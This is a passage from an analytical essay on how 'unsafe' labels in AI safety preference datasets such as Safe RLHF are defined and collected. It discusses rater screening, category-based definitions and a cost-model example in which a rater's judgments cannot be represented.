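Most people would call the acts in the middle column bad but permitted, like refusing to change seats for the newlyweds. Here a little harm is enough to make something "unsafe", just as a little dirt is enough to make something "dirty", and the line between safe and unsafe is much closer to harmless than the line between permitted and forbidden is.

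Some of the categories are not about degrees of harm. One of the 14 in Safe RLHF covers controversial topics and politics, including discussions of divisive subjects. A rater who sees nothing wrong with discussing politics can still mark such a response unsafe because the guidelines list it. Her verdict is then closer to "against the rules" than to "wrong".

The way Dai and colleagues recruited and checked raters encouraged this. Candidates had to match the researchers' answer keys at least 90 percent of the time, and 70 of about 200 succeeded. The researchers then rechecked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90 percent of the labels. This makes the labels consistent, but it selects for people who apply the researchers' line, whether or not they would draw it there themselves.

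Pandit and colleagues used a different definition, marking a response unsafe if it contained anything that could help someone do harm, whatever the user intended. An answer would therefore get the same label whether a toxicologist or a poisoner had asked the question. Differences between definitions may explain part of the disagreement between the two cost models.

There is some evidence that these verdicts still follow a scale of harm. Ji and colleagues asked people to grade how safe responses were, counting grades of 3 or lower as unsafe. Their cost model's scores tracked the grades, and its zero fell between grades 3 and 4, as expected if the verdicts mark a point on a single scale. But the same team wrote the guidelines and trained the model. Minor harms were also hard to identify. A separate model that sorted responses by severity was 93 percent accurate at separating safe from unsafe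 responses, but it identified only 47 percent of the minor harms, compared with 85 percent of the moderate ones.

Data with both kinds of label would allow a stricter test, which Murray and colleagues' stories about ungenerous acts could not provide. Suppose a user asks how to invest her savings. One response gives sound advice but swears at her, and the other politely tells her to spend everything on lottery tickets. Under the 14 categories, a rater could mark the first unsafe for vulgar language and the second safe, since no category covers foolish investments. Yet the same rater would probably rank the lottery advice as more harmful. If raters often gave such answers, "unsafe" could not mean "harmful beyond a certain point".

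A cost model cannot represent this rater's view. The comparison term requires the lottery advice to have a higher cost than the swearing, while the sign terms require the lottery advice to be below zero and the swearing to be above it. The total penalty is smallest when both costs are zero, so the model would place both responses on the line between safe and unsafe, although the rater thought neither was borderline. Dai and colleagues released their data, so researchers could count how many pairs fit this pattern.
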